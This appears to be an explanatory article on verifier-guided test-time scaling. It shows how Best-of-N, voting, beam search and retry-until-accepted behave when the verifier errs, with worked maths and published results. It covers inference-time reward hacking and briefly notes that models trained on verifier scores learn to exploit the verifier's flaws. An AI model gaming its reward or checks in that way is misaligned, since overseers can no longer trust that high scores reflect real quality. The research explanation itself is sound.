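# Reward hacking and verifier dependence in test-time scaling

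## What is verifier-guided test-time scaling?

Test-time scaling means using more computation when a language model answers a question, rather than during training, to get a better answer. In the verifier-guided form, a language model called the generator writes many candidate answers, and a second component called the verifier chooses among them by scoring or accepting them. The verifier can be a trained neural network, a general-purpose language model with grading instructions, or an ordinary program such as a test suite.

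The verifier's score is only a proxy for what the user wants. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) call the score the proxy reward, and the quality or correctness that people want the true reward. The two agree often enough to make the method useful, but not always, so a procedure that keeps the highest-scoring of many candidates will tend to keep ones that the verifier overrates.

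*A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four ways to spend computation at answer time: parallel scaling (many separate answers), sequential scaling (repeated revision of one answer), hybrids of the two, and internal scaling, in which training leads a model to reason at length before it answers. Internal scaling is the most widely adopted. According to Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, test-time scaling spread chiefly through long chains of reasoning that models learn by reinforcement learning. Selection by a verifier belongs to the parallel and hybrid families, and a developer can add it to a model that already reasons at length.

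### Origins and current use

Trained verifiers for language-model reasoning go back to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). The OpenAI group released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school maths problems, and trained a second model to estimate whether a given solution was correct. When a 6-billion-parameter verifier selected from 100 solutions per problem, produced by a generator of the same size, the pair slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. Accuracy declined when the number of solutions rose beyond 400.

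Two papers from 2024 made answer-time computation a research subject of its own. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) studied repeated sampling, in which a model generates complete answers independently, without a verifier guiding it. They tested DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues from GitHub. With one attempt per issue, the model solved 15.9% of the issues. With 250 attempts per issue, at least one attempt passed the project's tests on 56%. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared ways of using a fixed amount of computation. They found that a model given extra computation at answer time could outperform one 14 times larger, but only on problems that the smaller model sometimes solved without the extra computation.

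By September 2026, it was standard to sample several outputs and take the majority answer, or the best one when a verifier is available, according to *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026). The method also lets people run smaller models. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, Malach (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model eight attempts at each coding problem and used tests to select among them. The small model essentially matched a 32-billion-parameter model on one benchmark and beat it on three others, using about a quarter of the memory.

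### One problem, five procedures

In one GSM8K problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three for breakfast, bakes muffins with four, and sells the rest for two dollars each. The task is to find how much she makes a day. She sells 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs, so the answer is 18 dollars.

With single sampling, the generator writes one solution and the user receives it without a verifier checking it. If the solution leaves out the muffins, the user receives the answer 26.

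Suppose instead that the generator writes five solutions and a verifier scores each between 0 and 1. The solutions and scores are invented for illustration.

| Sample | Working | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 − 3 − 4 = 9, then 9 × 2 | 18 | 0.80 |
| B | 16 − 3 = 13, then 13 × 2 | 26 | 0.55 |
| C | 16 − 3 = 13, then 13 × 2 | 26 | 0.20 |
| D | 3 + 4 = 7, 16 − 7 = 9, then 9 × 2 | 18 | 0.60 |
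| E | 16 − 3 = 13, then 13 × 2 | 26 | 0.25 |

Majority voting counts final answers and ignores the scores and the working. Here 26 wins by three to two. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method on the hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning agree on an answer more often than mistaken ones do. The method raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%, but it fails when too many samples make the same mistake, such as forgetting the muffins.

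Best-of-N samples N complete solutions to a problem. The verifier receives the problem and a solution and outputs a score, and the procedure returns the solution with the highest score. Here that is sample A, so the user gets 18. If the verifier had given sample B 0.85 instead of 0.55, the user would have got 26.

Verifier-weighted voting adds up the same scores for each final answer and returns the answer with the largest total. The answer 18 gets 0.80 + 0.60 = 1.40, and the answer 26 gets 0.55 + 0.20 + 0.25 = 1.00. If B's score rises to 0.85, the total for 26 is 1.30, and 18 still wins. One overrated solution therefore does less damage here than in Best-of-N, but many overrated solutions with the same wrong answer would still make that answer win. *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier* (Li, Lin et al., 2022) compared all three procedures on GSM8K with 100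 samples per problem. With OpenAI's code-davinci-002 as generator, majority voting reached 80.0%, Best-of-N only 65.9%, and weighted voting 82.3%. With the weaker davinci model, Best-of-N beat majority voting, 27.0% to 21.3%, and weighted voting again did best, at 30.6%.

Beam search uses the verifier before any solution is complete. In Snell and colleagues' version, with N = 4 and a beam width of M = 2, the generator writes four candidate first steps. The verifier scores each one, and the search keeps the best N/M = 2. The generator then writes M = 2 continuations of each, which makes four partial solutions again, and the cycle repeats until the solutions end or the search reaches 40 rounds. A weighted vote then picks the final answer. In the egg problem, one candidate first step might be "16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs to sell" and another "16 − 3 = 13 eggs to sell". Dropping the second gets rid of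 samples like B, C and E before the generator has finished them, but if the search drops the first by mistake, it can lose the right answer for good.

The beam width M above is the number of continuations that each surviving partial solution receives. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Gao and Wang, 2023) instead uses "beam size" for the number of partial solutions that survive each round.

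Voting and Best-of-N cannot return a correct answer that the generator never wrote. Beam search can steer the generator towards such an answer. However, Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* that it may also concentrate the whole search in a region that the verifier wrongly scores high.

### Kinds of verifier

The oldest kind of trained verifier is the outcome scorer, or outcome reward model, which estimates whether a complete solution is correct. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a generator on the training problems, sampled 100 solutions to each, and labelled every solution only by whether its final answer was correct. They then trained the verifier to predict those labels. This labelling takes little work, but it marks a solution as correct even when faulty reasoning reaches the right number. Some later outcome scorers are language models that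 answer in words. In *ScalePRM* (2025), the verifier receives a problem and a solution followed by the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?".

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to mark steps as positive, negative or neutral, and collected 800,000 labels across 75,000 solutions. Their PRM outputs the probability that each step is correct, and a solution's score is the product of these probabilities. Three steps at 0.9 each therefore give 0.73, and a single step at 0.1 keeps the score at or below 0.1.

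An outcome value model (OVM) also scores partial solutions, but it estimates something else, namely the chance that the solution will end in the correct answer. Take the true statement "16 − 3 = 13 eggs remain after breakfast". A good PRM should score it near 1. A good OVM should score it lower if the generator, having written that line, often goes on to forget the muffins. Yu and colleagues train an OVM without any step labels. They sample many solutions, label each 1 or 0 by its final answer, copy that label onto every step, and minimise the squared error between the model's output and the label. The constant that minimises squared error over a set of labels is their mean, so the ideal output for a partial solution x is

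(number of sampled solutions that begin with x and end correctly) ÷ (number that begin with x),

which is an estimate of the probability of success from x onwards. The names in the literature do not always follow this distinction. Snell and colleagues call their verifier a PRM, yet they trained it on the success rates of continuations sampled from each step, which makes it a value model in Yu's sense.

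A prompted judge is a general language model that follows written grading instructions, so it needs no training for the task. The prompt in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the model the task, the criteria and two attempts, and asks it to rate each attempt from 1 (incorrect) to 20 (correct). Ordinary judges that output a single whole-number score gave tied scores in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* therefore averages all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each.

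Lastly, the verifier can be a program. A proof checker for the formal language Lean accepts or rejects a proof, and a test suite runs candidate code and compares outputs. People write these verifiers rather than train them. Tests cover only the cases their author included, so they can accept incorrect code. They can also reject correct code. Brown and colleagues checked 122 competitive-programming problems and found 35 where the tests rejected solutions that the dataset lists as correct.

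### Coverage and the accuracy of the chosen answer

Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one sampled answer is correct, whether or not anything then selects it. For a single problem it follows from the pass rate p, the probability that one attempt is correct. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

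With p = 0.05, one attempt gives 5%, 16 attempts give 1 − 0.95^16 = 56%, and 100 attempts give 99.4%.

The user gets this 99.4% accuracy only if the verifier is perfect. The 100 attempts contain about five correct answers, so a random pick is right only 5% of the time, the same as a single attempt. A verifier that finds a correct answer half the time when the pool contains one would give about 50% accuracy. The accuracy of the chosen answer is coverage multiplied by the chance of picking correctly from a pool that contains a correct answer, and that chance can shrink as the pool grows.

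The gap between coverage and the accuracy of the selected answers can be very large. Brown and colleagues sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, a set of competition problems. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the accuracy of their best selection method, which used majority voting and a reward model, rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. More recent verifiers do better, at least on other tasks. Kwok and colleagues report that an ideal selector with access to every attempt on the Terminal-Bench V2 leaderboard would solve 98.9% of the tasks, and that their own verifier reached 86.5%.

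Researchers compute coverage for each problem and then average the results, because putting a benchmark's average pass rate into the formula can give the wrong result. If half the problems have p = 0.1 and the other half have p = 0, the average is 0.05, but coverage can never exceed 50%. For a problem with n samples, of which c are correct, they compute the fraction of size-k subsets that contain at least one correct sample.

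### Settings that people choose by hand

Verifier-guided test-time scaling requires choosing a sampling budget, which covers the number of samples N, the beam width, the division of samples among problems, and the temperature, which controls how random the generator's word choices are. The verifier also has settings. If the system stops at the first acceptable answer, it needs an acceptance threshold, the score above which an answer counts as good enough. A prompted judge needs a prompt that includes the criteria and the scoring scale.

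The published values often come from quick trials or convenience. Cobbe and colleagues chose N = 100 because it captured most of the benefit with modest compute, and chose a temperature of 0.7 by experiment. Wang and colleagues used sampling settings similar to those suggested in earlier work on open-ended text, though they report that their method is not very sensitive to these settings. Li, Lightman and Yu also used 100 samples in their experiments, perhaps because earlier work did or because it is a round number.

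Tuning requires a great many samples and problems with known answers, which a deployed system usually lacks, so reusing tuned values is tempting. To sort problems by difficulty before choosing a search method for each group, Snell and colleagues drew 2,048 samples per question, eight times the largest budget they were tuning, and did not count that computation in their comparisons. But a tuned value also depends on the model and data used to tune it. *SETS* (2025) defines the best settings for a given amount of computation on a specific dataset and model. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that the best strategy depends heavily on the generator, the PRM and the difficulty of the problems. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, found that no strategy was best across all eight models and four datasets they tested.

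### Reward hacking without training

A badly chosen setting can make the returned answers worse as well as waste computation. Raising a setting that strengthens selection, such as N, increases the average proxy reward of the returned answers and moves them further from what the generator would typically write. Khalaf and colleagues say that inference-time reward hacking occurs when, past some value of the setting, the average true reward falls below its level at that value while the proxy reward keeps rising. The largest such value is the hacking threshold. Because the definition concerns averages, one overrated solution to the egg problem is a verifier error but does not by itself count as hacking.

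The phrase "reward hacking" more often refers to a problem in training, where a developer uses the verifier's score as the reward and updates the generator's weights to increase it. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on PRM scores can learn to exploit systematic flaws in the PRM without reasoning any better. Such a model writes flawed but high-scoring answers more often than before, even when it answers only once.

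In Best-of-N, the weights stay fixed, and the generator writes flawed answers at the same rate at N = 100 as at N = 1. A larger N raises the chance that the pool contains a flawed answer that the verifier ranks first. Suppose that 1% of a generator's answers are wrong in a way that makes the verifier score them above everything else. A user who takes a single sample gets such an answer 1% of the time, while a user who takes the best of 100 gets one about 63% of the time (1 − 0.99^100). This increase requires no intent or learning. Beam search also leaves the weights fixed, though the steps it keeps affect what the generator writes next.

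Setting N back to 1 immediately undoes hacking by selection, but a model that learned to exploit its verifier in training will continue to do so until it is retrained. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) describes how the same kind of verification signal can serve as a reward in training or guide search at answer time, so both kinds of hacking can occur together. If a developer uses one verifier for both purposes, lowering N removes only the hacking that selection adds.

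## Why can taking more samples make the chosen answer worse?

As N grows, the result of Best-of-N depends on a smaller and smaller group of answers at the top of the verifier's ranking. More samples help if those answers are good, but they can hurt if most of those answers rank highly because of the verifier's mistakes. This can happen even when the verifier ranks ordinary answers well.

### The winner's curse

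Khalaf and colleagues describe Best-of-N as subject to the winner's curse, a term from auction theory. Each bidder estimates what an item is worth, and the highest estimate wins. Even if the estimates are right on average, the highest one is usually too high, so the winner overpays. In Best-of-N, the verifier's scores are like the bids, and picking the highest one selects for the verifier's errors as well as for quality.

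This explains why the winner's score exaggerates its quality. It does not explain why the quality itself should fall. Suppose that true quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the verifier adds an independent normal error, also with variance 1. For an answer with score s,

expected true quality = s × (variance of quality) ÷ (variance of quality + variance of error) = s/2.

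So on average half of the winner's score is quality and half is error, whatever N is.

| N | Winner's average score | Winner's average true quality | Average overrating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

As the number of samples grows, the verifier overrates the chosen answer by more, but the answer's average quality also rises. A noisier verifier slows this rise but never reverses it. If the error variance is 9 instead of 1, the best of 100 samples has an average quality of 0.79, which is still higher than the best of 10 with the same verifier.

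Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derived the same formula. They also measured a decline in true reward, which the formula rules out. They concluded that either the errors had a different distribution or something besides independent noise contributed to the decline.

Heavy-tailed verifier errors are one possible explanation. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so extreme values are rare but not negligible. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) notes that when the sum of two independent heavy-tailed variables is large, it is probably because one value is extreme rather than because both are fairly large. The paper studies training with a penalty for drifting away from the original model, but the same reasoning applies to selection. If the verifier's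 errors have heavy tails and true quality does not, an enormous score is almost certainly due to an enormous error. The chosen answer is still better than average at moderate N, but at very large N it is whichever answer drew the most extreme error, and its expected quality falls back towards that of a single random sample.

Independent errors of this sort affect good and bad answers equally, so in the limit they cancel the benefit of selection but do no further harm. Best-of-N can do much worse than a single sample only if the highest-scoring answers are worse than average.

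### A ranking that is wrong only at the top

Khalaf and colleagues simplify the analysis by replacing scores with quantiles. An answer's quantile, u, is the share of the generator's possible answers that have a lower proxy reward. For a single random answer, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever scale the verifier uses. All N samples fall below a given u with probability u^N, so the chosen answer's quantile, the highest of the N, has density N × u^(N−1). The expected true reward of Best-of-N is the average of the true reward at each u, weighted by this density.

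Now suppose that true reward equals u, except in the top 5% of the ranking, where it is 0. These could be answers that flatter the verifier in some way it never learned to discount. The top 5% add nothing to the average, so the integral runs only from 0 to 0.95:

expected true reward = N/(N+1) × 0.95^(N+1).

The first factor rises with N because selection picks better answers from among the sound ones. The second falls because the pool is more likely to contain an answer from the flawed 5%, and any such answer is chosen over the sound ones.

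| N | Winner's average proxy quantile | Chance that the winner is flawed | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 5% | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 19% | 0.62 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 56% | 0.39 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 96% | 0.04 |

Best-of-N performs best at N = 4. From N = 14 onwards, it does worse than a single sample, and at N = 64 the returned answer is nearly always worthless. Yet this verifier is good by an ordinary test, since it scores the better of two random answers higher about 90% of the time.

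If a share δ of the ranking is flawed, going from N to N+1 samples multiplies the expected true reward by (1 − δ) ÷ (1 − 1/(N+1)²). The extra sample helps as long as N + 1 is less than 1/√δ. With δ = 1%, the expected true reward peaks at N = 9 and N = 10, which tie at 0.81. With δ = 0.01%, it peaks at N = 99 and N = 100. Making the flaw a hundred times rarer therefore allows only about ten times as many samples before the expected true reward starts to fall.

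The decline can be more gradual. In another example from Khalaf and colleagues, true reward is proportional to u^12 × (1 − u), so it peaks at about the 92nd percentile of the ranking and falls to zero at the very top. On a scale where the best answer has reward 1, a single sample earns 0.19 on average, the best of 12 earns 0.68 and the best of 80 earns 0.32. Best-of-N does worse than a single sample only when N exceeds 156, so it can be well past its peak and still beat no selection. A user who compares only N = 80 with N = 1 would see an improvement and miss the larger one at N = 12.

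They also built an example from real text, using 60,000 generated summaries of one Reddit post and treating a reward model's scores as the true reward. The proxy agreed with these scores except among the best 5% to 20% of summaries, depending on the version, where they reversed the relation. As more samples were taken, the true reward of the Best-of-N winner rose at first and then fell.

In all these examples, different parts of the ranking matter at different N. The gain from a second sample is exactly twice the covariance between true reward and u, which depends on the whole ranking and is positive whenever better answers tend to rank higher. With 100 samples, the winner typically comes from the top 1%, and the other 99% hardly matter. A test on random pairs of answers therefore mostly measures parts of the ranking that have little effect on the choice at large N. Average accuracy can still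 be informative if verifiers that are more accurate overall also make fewer errors at the top. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence of this. Reward models with similar loss on held-out comparisons were about equally robust to selection, whether that loss came from their size or their training data.

### How often the curve can turn

Khalaf and colleagues generalise from these examples in a theorem that they title "Inevitability of Reward Hacking". By this theorem, for any bounded true reward, the expected true reward of Best-of-N either moves in one direction as N grows or turns exactly once. That leaves four regimes:

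- Monotonic improvement: true reward keeps rising.
- Reward hacking: it rises and then falls.
- Reward grokking: it falls and then rises.
- Immediate decline: it falls from the start.

As stated, the theorem is too strong. Suppose true reward is 1 for answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the proxy ranking and for those in the top 1%, and 0 for all others. The expected true reward is then 0.9^N − 0.5^N + 1 − 0.99^N. It rises from 0.41 at N = 1 to 0.63 at N = 3, falls to 0.29 at N = 25, then climbs back to 0.63 at N = 100 and approaches 1 as N grows, so it has two turning points. The proof has a gap where it applies a classical result on how often an integral can change sign. That result requires a fixed function under the integral, but the function in the proof changes with N.

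The conclusion holds if true reward, plotted against the proxy quantile, changes direction at most once. The example with the flawed top 5% meets this condition because true reward climbs steadily and then drops. A verifier with one kind of blind spot may well meet it too. The condition would fail for a verifier that overrates one sort of mediocre answer but recognises excellent ones, and someone who stopped adding samples at the first peak would then stop too early.

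The paper also sorts the regimes by the slope of true reward at the two ends of the ranking. The slope at the top determines what happens at very large N, but what happens at N = 1 depends on the covariance over the whole ranking, so the slope at the bottom is not enough to predict it. For example, if true reward rises over the worst tenth of the ranking and then falls at the same rate over the rest, the slope at the bottom is positive, but the second sample already does harm.

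"Inevitable" is therefore misleading, because two of the four regimes contain no rise and fall, and in one of those, more samples always help. If true reward declines at the very top of the ranking, a large enough N will inevitably reach that decline, though the N required may be impractically large. The analysis also assumes independent samples from an unchanged generator and a verifier that never gives two answers the same score. A pass/fail check badly violates the second assumption because it has only two possible scores.

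### Measured curves

Researchers had often noticed the decline before 2022, and Cobbe and colleagues had reported one beyond 400 samples, but Gao and colleagues were the first to measure it carefully. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They used this model to label which answer scored higher in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They used each smaller model as the proxy in Best-of-N, with answers from a 1.2-billion-parameter generator. As N increased, the true reward of the chosen answer rose and then fell.

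They plotted the results against a measure of how far selection moves the returned answers from the generator's usual ones. This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. For Best-of-N it depends only on N. The density N × u^(N−1) has an average logarithm of

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N,

which is 5.9 at N = 1,000 and 10.0 at N = 60,000. With d for the square root of this quantity, the measured true reward, counted from zero at N = 1, fitted the curve

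true reward = d × (α − β × d),

where α sets how fast true reward climbs at first and β how strongly it bends down. Gao and colleagues chose this form after seeing data only up to N = 1,000. It went on to predict the results up to N = 60,000, which is better evidence than a fit made afterwards.

The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Because KL grows roughly with the logarithm of N, a modest change in β changes the best N a lot. If the peak is at d = 1.5, the best N is about 25. Halving β doubles the best d to 3 and raises the best N to about 22,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β. A larger, 6-billion-parameter generator gained less from selection, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL as the smaller generator's.

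Gao and colleagues suggest that the decline occurs mainly because strong selection picks answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, a proxy may learn to keep raising the score as length increases. Selection then picks answers far longer than any in the data, where extra length no longer makes an answer better. They offer this as an interpretation and did not test it separately.

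Results for individual prompts vary a lot around these averages. On the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the true reward rose, fell and rose again as N increased. The best of 10 was "A sponge", with a true reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado. The proxy scored it much higher, but its true reward was −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a definition of a pothole, with a true reward of 0.55. The larger model, which assigns the true reward, therefore scored the pothole above the sponge, the usual answer to the riddle. This "true" reward is itself a proxy for human judgement, so the measured decline leaves out errors the two models share.

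Khalaf and colleagues ran a similar experiment with proxies of 44 million parameters. A 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model generated the answers, and AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, supplied the true reward. They trained proxies on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 and 80,000 preference pairs, either with clean labels or with 25% label noise to imitate disagreement among human raters. They repeated each combination with four random seeds, and each proxy scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts.

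Some curves rose and then fell, even with clean labels, although noise made this more pronounced. Others fell from the start. In some runs with noisy labels on 20,000 and 80,000 pairs, the curves stayed flat or declined over small and medium N, then rose suddenly at large N. The rise and fall was more apparent with less training data. The researchers suggest that the errors of a proxy trained on more data may appear at small N, so that the decline begins at once. This explanation is speculative and odd, since more data should make a proxy better. If a curve falls from the first extra sample, the proxy's ranking correlates negatively with true reward, so picking at random would be better. The results show that several regimes occur with trained models, but they give little evidence of how often each would occur with the far larger verifiers now in use.

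### What more training data buys

Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, and that above this number, more data gave higher true reward and less decline. They could not find a clean law for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model's scores as the true reward and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they tried values of N up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average true reward at any N.

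This peak grew roughly as the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation and a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact form is less certain than the general finding that returns diminish fast. The square root of log M increases by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The pattern also held with noisy labels, a third of which differed from the clean ones.

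In their simplified model with normally distributed rewards, the gain is at most about √(log M) with M comparisons and at most about √K with a KL divergence of K, whichever is smaller. Since the KL divergence of Best-of-N is close to log N − 1, it makes sense to let log N grow in step with log M. Increasing N faster than that wastes samples on distinctions that the data cannot support.

Reaching this limit does not by itself lower true reward. In their proofs, Aouad and colleagues use an ideal proxy whose score for each answer equals the average true reward of such answers, given the comparisons. With this proxy, expected true reward always equals expected proxy reward, so increasing N may stop helping but never lowers expected true reward. It can fall only if the proxy's scores for some answers are more confident than its data justify.

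### How large the loss can be

The best N depends on the shape of true reward at the top of the ranking, which a user rarely knows. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask what can be guaranteed from cruder information, namely the average size of the verifier's errors and how often the generator writes good answers. They bound the regret of Best-of-N, which is the expected true reward of some better way of answering minus that of Best-of-N. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

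regret ≤ C/N + √(N × ε²).

Here ε² is the mean squared difference between proxy reward and true reward over the generator's ordinary answers. C measures how rarely the generator writes the answers that the better method would give, so a large C is bad. Suppose answers are either right or wrong, and we compare Best-of-N with a method that returns only the generator's correct answers, in their usual proportions. If the pass rate is p, that method gives each correct answer 1/p times as often as the generator does, so C = 1/p. A pass rate of 5% means C = 20. Huang and colleagues call C a coverage coefficient, but it differs from the other quantity called coverage, which is the share of problems with at least one correct sample.

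The first term, C/N, shrinks with N because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term accounts for the verifier's error on the chosen answer. That answer is one of the N candidates, so the verifier's squared error on it cannot exceed the sum of the squared errors on all N, which averages N × ε². Taking the square root bounds the average error on the chosen answer by √(N × ε²). A verifier that is typically off by 0.01 can be off by as much as 0.1, on average, on the answer it picks from 100.

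The two terms are equal at

N = (C/ε)^(2/3),

which is also where the best N lies, up to constants. With C = 20 and ε = 0.01, this gives N ≈ 159, and each term is about 0.13. If the pass rate drops from 40% to 5%, C becomes eight times as large and the best N four times as large. Reducing ε to an eighth also quadruples the best N, while halving it multiplies the best N by only 1.6. The guaranteed regret at the best N is proportional to C^(1/3) × ε^(2/3), so halving ε lowers it by 37%.

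These numbers illustrate how the best N changes, but they are unsuitable for choosing it. A verifier with ε = 0.1 would be accurate by most standards, yet the terms balance at N ≈ 34, where their sum exceeds 1, the largest possible loss. The bound is loose because it holds for every pattern of errors with the same mean square. In the example with a flawed share δ at the top of the ranking, ε² is about δ, and the loss compared with a perfect answer is roughly 1/N + δ × N. For δ = 1% and N = 10, the flaw adds about 0.1 to the loss, while the second term of the bound is 0.32.

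Huang and colleagues also prove that the guarantee cannot be much improved. For any N, they construct a problem on which Best-of-N has a regret of about √(N × ε²), by placing the errors on answers so rare that only a large pool is likely to contain them. For any N there is also a problem with a regret of about ε^(2/3), or about 0.05 when ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, so no choice of N is safe on all problems. They derive a lower limit of √(C × ε²) on the worst-case regret of any selection method, which is about 0.01 for the same ε when C is close to 1. Their own method, InferenceTimePessimism, comes within a constant factor of this limit. These are worst-case results, so they don't show that Best-of-N does this badly on any particular maths benchmark.

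When answers are either right or wrong, the ratio 1/p is the same for every correct answer, and the first term of the bound improves from C/N to e^(−N/C). With C = 1/p, this term is e^(−Np), almost exactly the chance that N samples contain no correct answer. The best N becomes roughly C × log(1/ε), or 92 for C = 20 and ε = 0.01. With a well-chosen N, Best-of-N performs close to the limit for any method. A more accurate verifier hardly changes the best N in this case, but it still lowers the regret.

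### Grade-school maths with four verifiers

Huang and colleagues tested Best-of-N on GSM8K, where true reward is simply whether the final answer is correct, so no second reward model has to stand in for the truth. They generated about 20,000 answers per problem and drew pools from them. With OASST, a reward model of 1.4 billion parameters and the smallest of the four they tried, accuracy improved at first and then declined as N grew. At N = 8,192, the accuracy of Best-of-N differed from that of a single sample by the following percentages:

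| Generator | OASST | GEMMA-RM | LLAMA-RM | ARMO-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +4.1% | +12.1% | +13.1% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +1.2% | +5.7% | +5.9% |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +22.5% | +58.3% | +63.7% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4% | +11.5% | +27.4% | +30.5% |

The changes are relative, so a generator with 50% accuracy that loses 12.1% ends up at 44%. The reward models are ordered by size, and the result improves from left to right in every row. With OASST, all four generators finished below their single-sample accuracy. With each of the other three reward models, all four finished above it, although the +1.2% for Phi-3-Small is close to its margin of error. Mistral-7B had both the largest loss and the largest gains from the same pool of answers, so a generator that can gain a lot from selection can also lose a lot with a poor verifier.

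The scores of Gemma-2-2B's answers to one GSM8K problem suggest why a good verifier might avoid the decline altogether. ARMO-RM scored at least one correct answer above every wrong one. With a large enough N, Best-of-N would therefore always return a correct answer to this problem, however many wrong answers had fairly high scores. This monotonic improvement requires only that the top of the ranking be right. But the evidence comes from about 20,000 samples on one problem. If the generator wrote a wrong answer that ARMO-RM rates above all the correct ones only once in a million attempts, those samples would probably not include it.

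## What happens when a pass/fail check sometimes accepts wrong answers?

A test suite accepts or rejects each program rather than ranking them, so a system can keep sampling until one passes, which is called rejection sampling or resampling. The accuracy of this procedure on a problem depends on the pass rate p, the true acceptance rate t (the probability that the verifier accepts a correct answer) and the false acceptance rate f (the probability that it accepts a wrong one).

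### Retrying until the verifier accepts

A single attempt is correct and accepted with probability p × t, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p) × f. Otherwise the verifier rejects the attempt and the system tries again. If the attempts are independent, earlier rejections do not change the next attempt's chances, so the accuracy of the returned answer is

accuracy = pt ÷ (pt + (1 − p)f).

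The number of attempts does not appear in this formula. A larger budget makes it more likely that the verifier accepts something, but the accuracy of what it accepts stays the same. For a verifier with t = 0.9 and f = 0.05:

| Pass rate | Accuracy of the accepted answer | Average attempts until acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 4.5 |
| 5% | 49% | 11 |
| 1% | 15% | 17 |

The verifier's error rates are the same in every row, but accepted answers to hard problems are the least likely to be correct. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by t/f, which is 18 here. The odds rise from 1:4 to 18:4 at a pass rate of 20%, but only from 1:99 to 18:99 at a pass rate of 1%. Reaching 90% accuracy on the hardest problems would require a false acceptance rate of about 0.1%, fifty times lower than the rate used here.

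If the false-positive rate f is zero, every accepted answer is correct, however hard the problem. A proof checker comes close to this. If it sometimes rejects correct proofs, the system needs more attempts but loses no accuracy.

Real systems stop after some number of attempts, N. If the verifier accepts a single attempt with probability s, the chance of returning a correct answer is the accuracy above multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)^N (Iyengar, 2026, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*). At a pass rate of 1%, ten attempts return a correct answer 7% of the time, a wrong one 38% of the time and nothing 55% of the time. With 100 attempts, the figures are 15%, 84% and less than 1%. The chance of a correct answer never falls as N grows, but on a hard problem most of the additional answers the verifier accepts are wrong.

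False acceptances do limited damage when the number of attempts is small. Iyengar proves that, compared with a verifier that accepts the same correct answers and no wrong ones, false acceptances lower the success rate by at most N × f, where N is the number of attempts and f is the false acceptance rate. With ten attempts and f = 0.1%, the success rate falls by at most one percentage point.

Best-of-N has a similar weakness when the system accepts any winner with a high enough score. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) shows that if the number of good candidates in the pool stays fixed, adding samples can only raise the chance of accepting a bad winner.

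### Thresholds and the ROC curve

Setting a threshold turns a scored verifier into a pass/fail check. With a higher threshold, the verifier accepts fewer wrong answers, but also fewer correct ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting t, the fraction of correct answers accepted, against f, the fraction of wrong answers accepted, with one point for each threshold.

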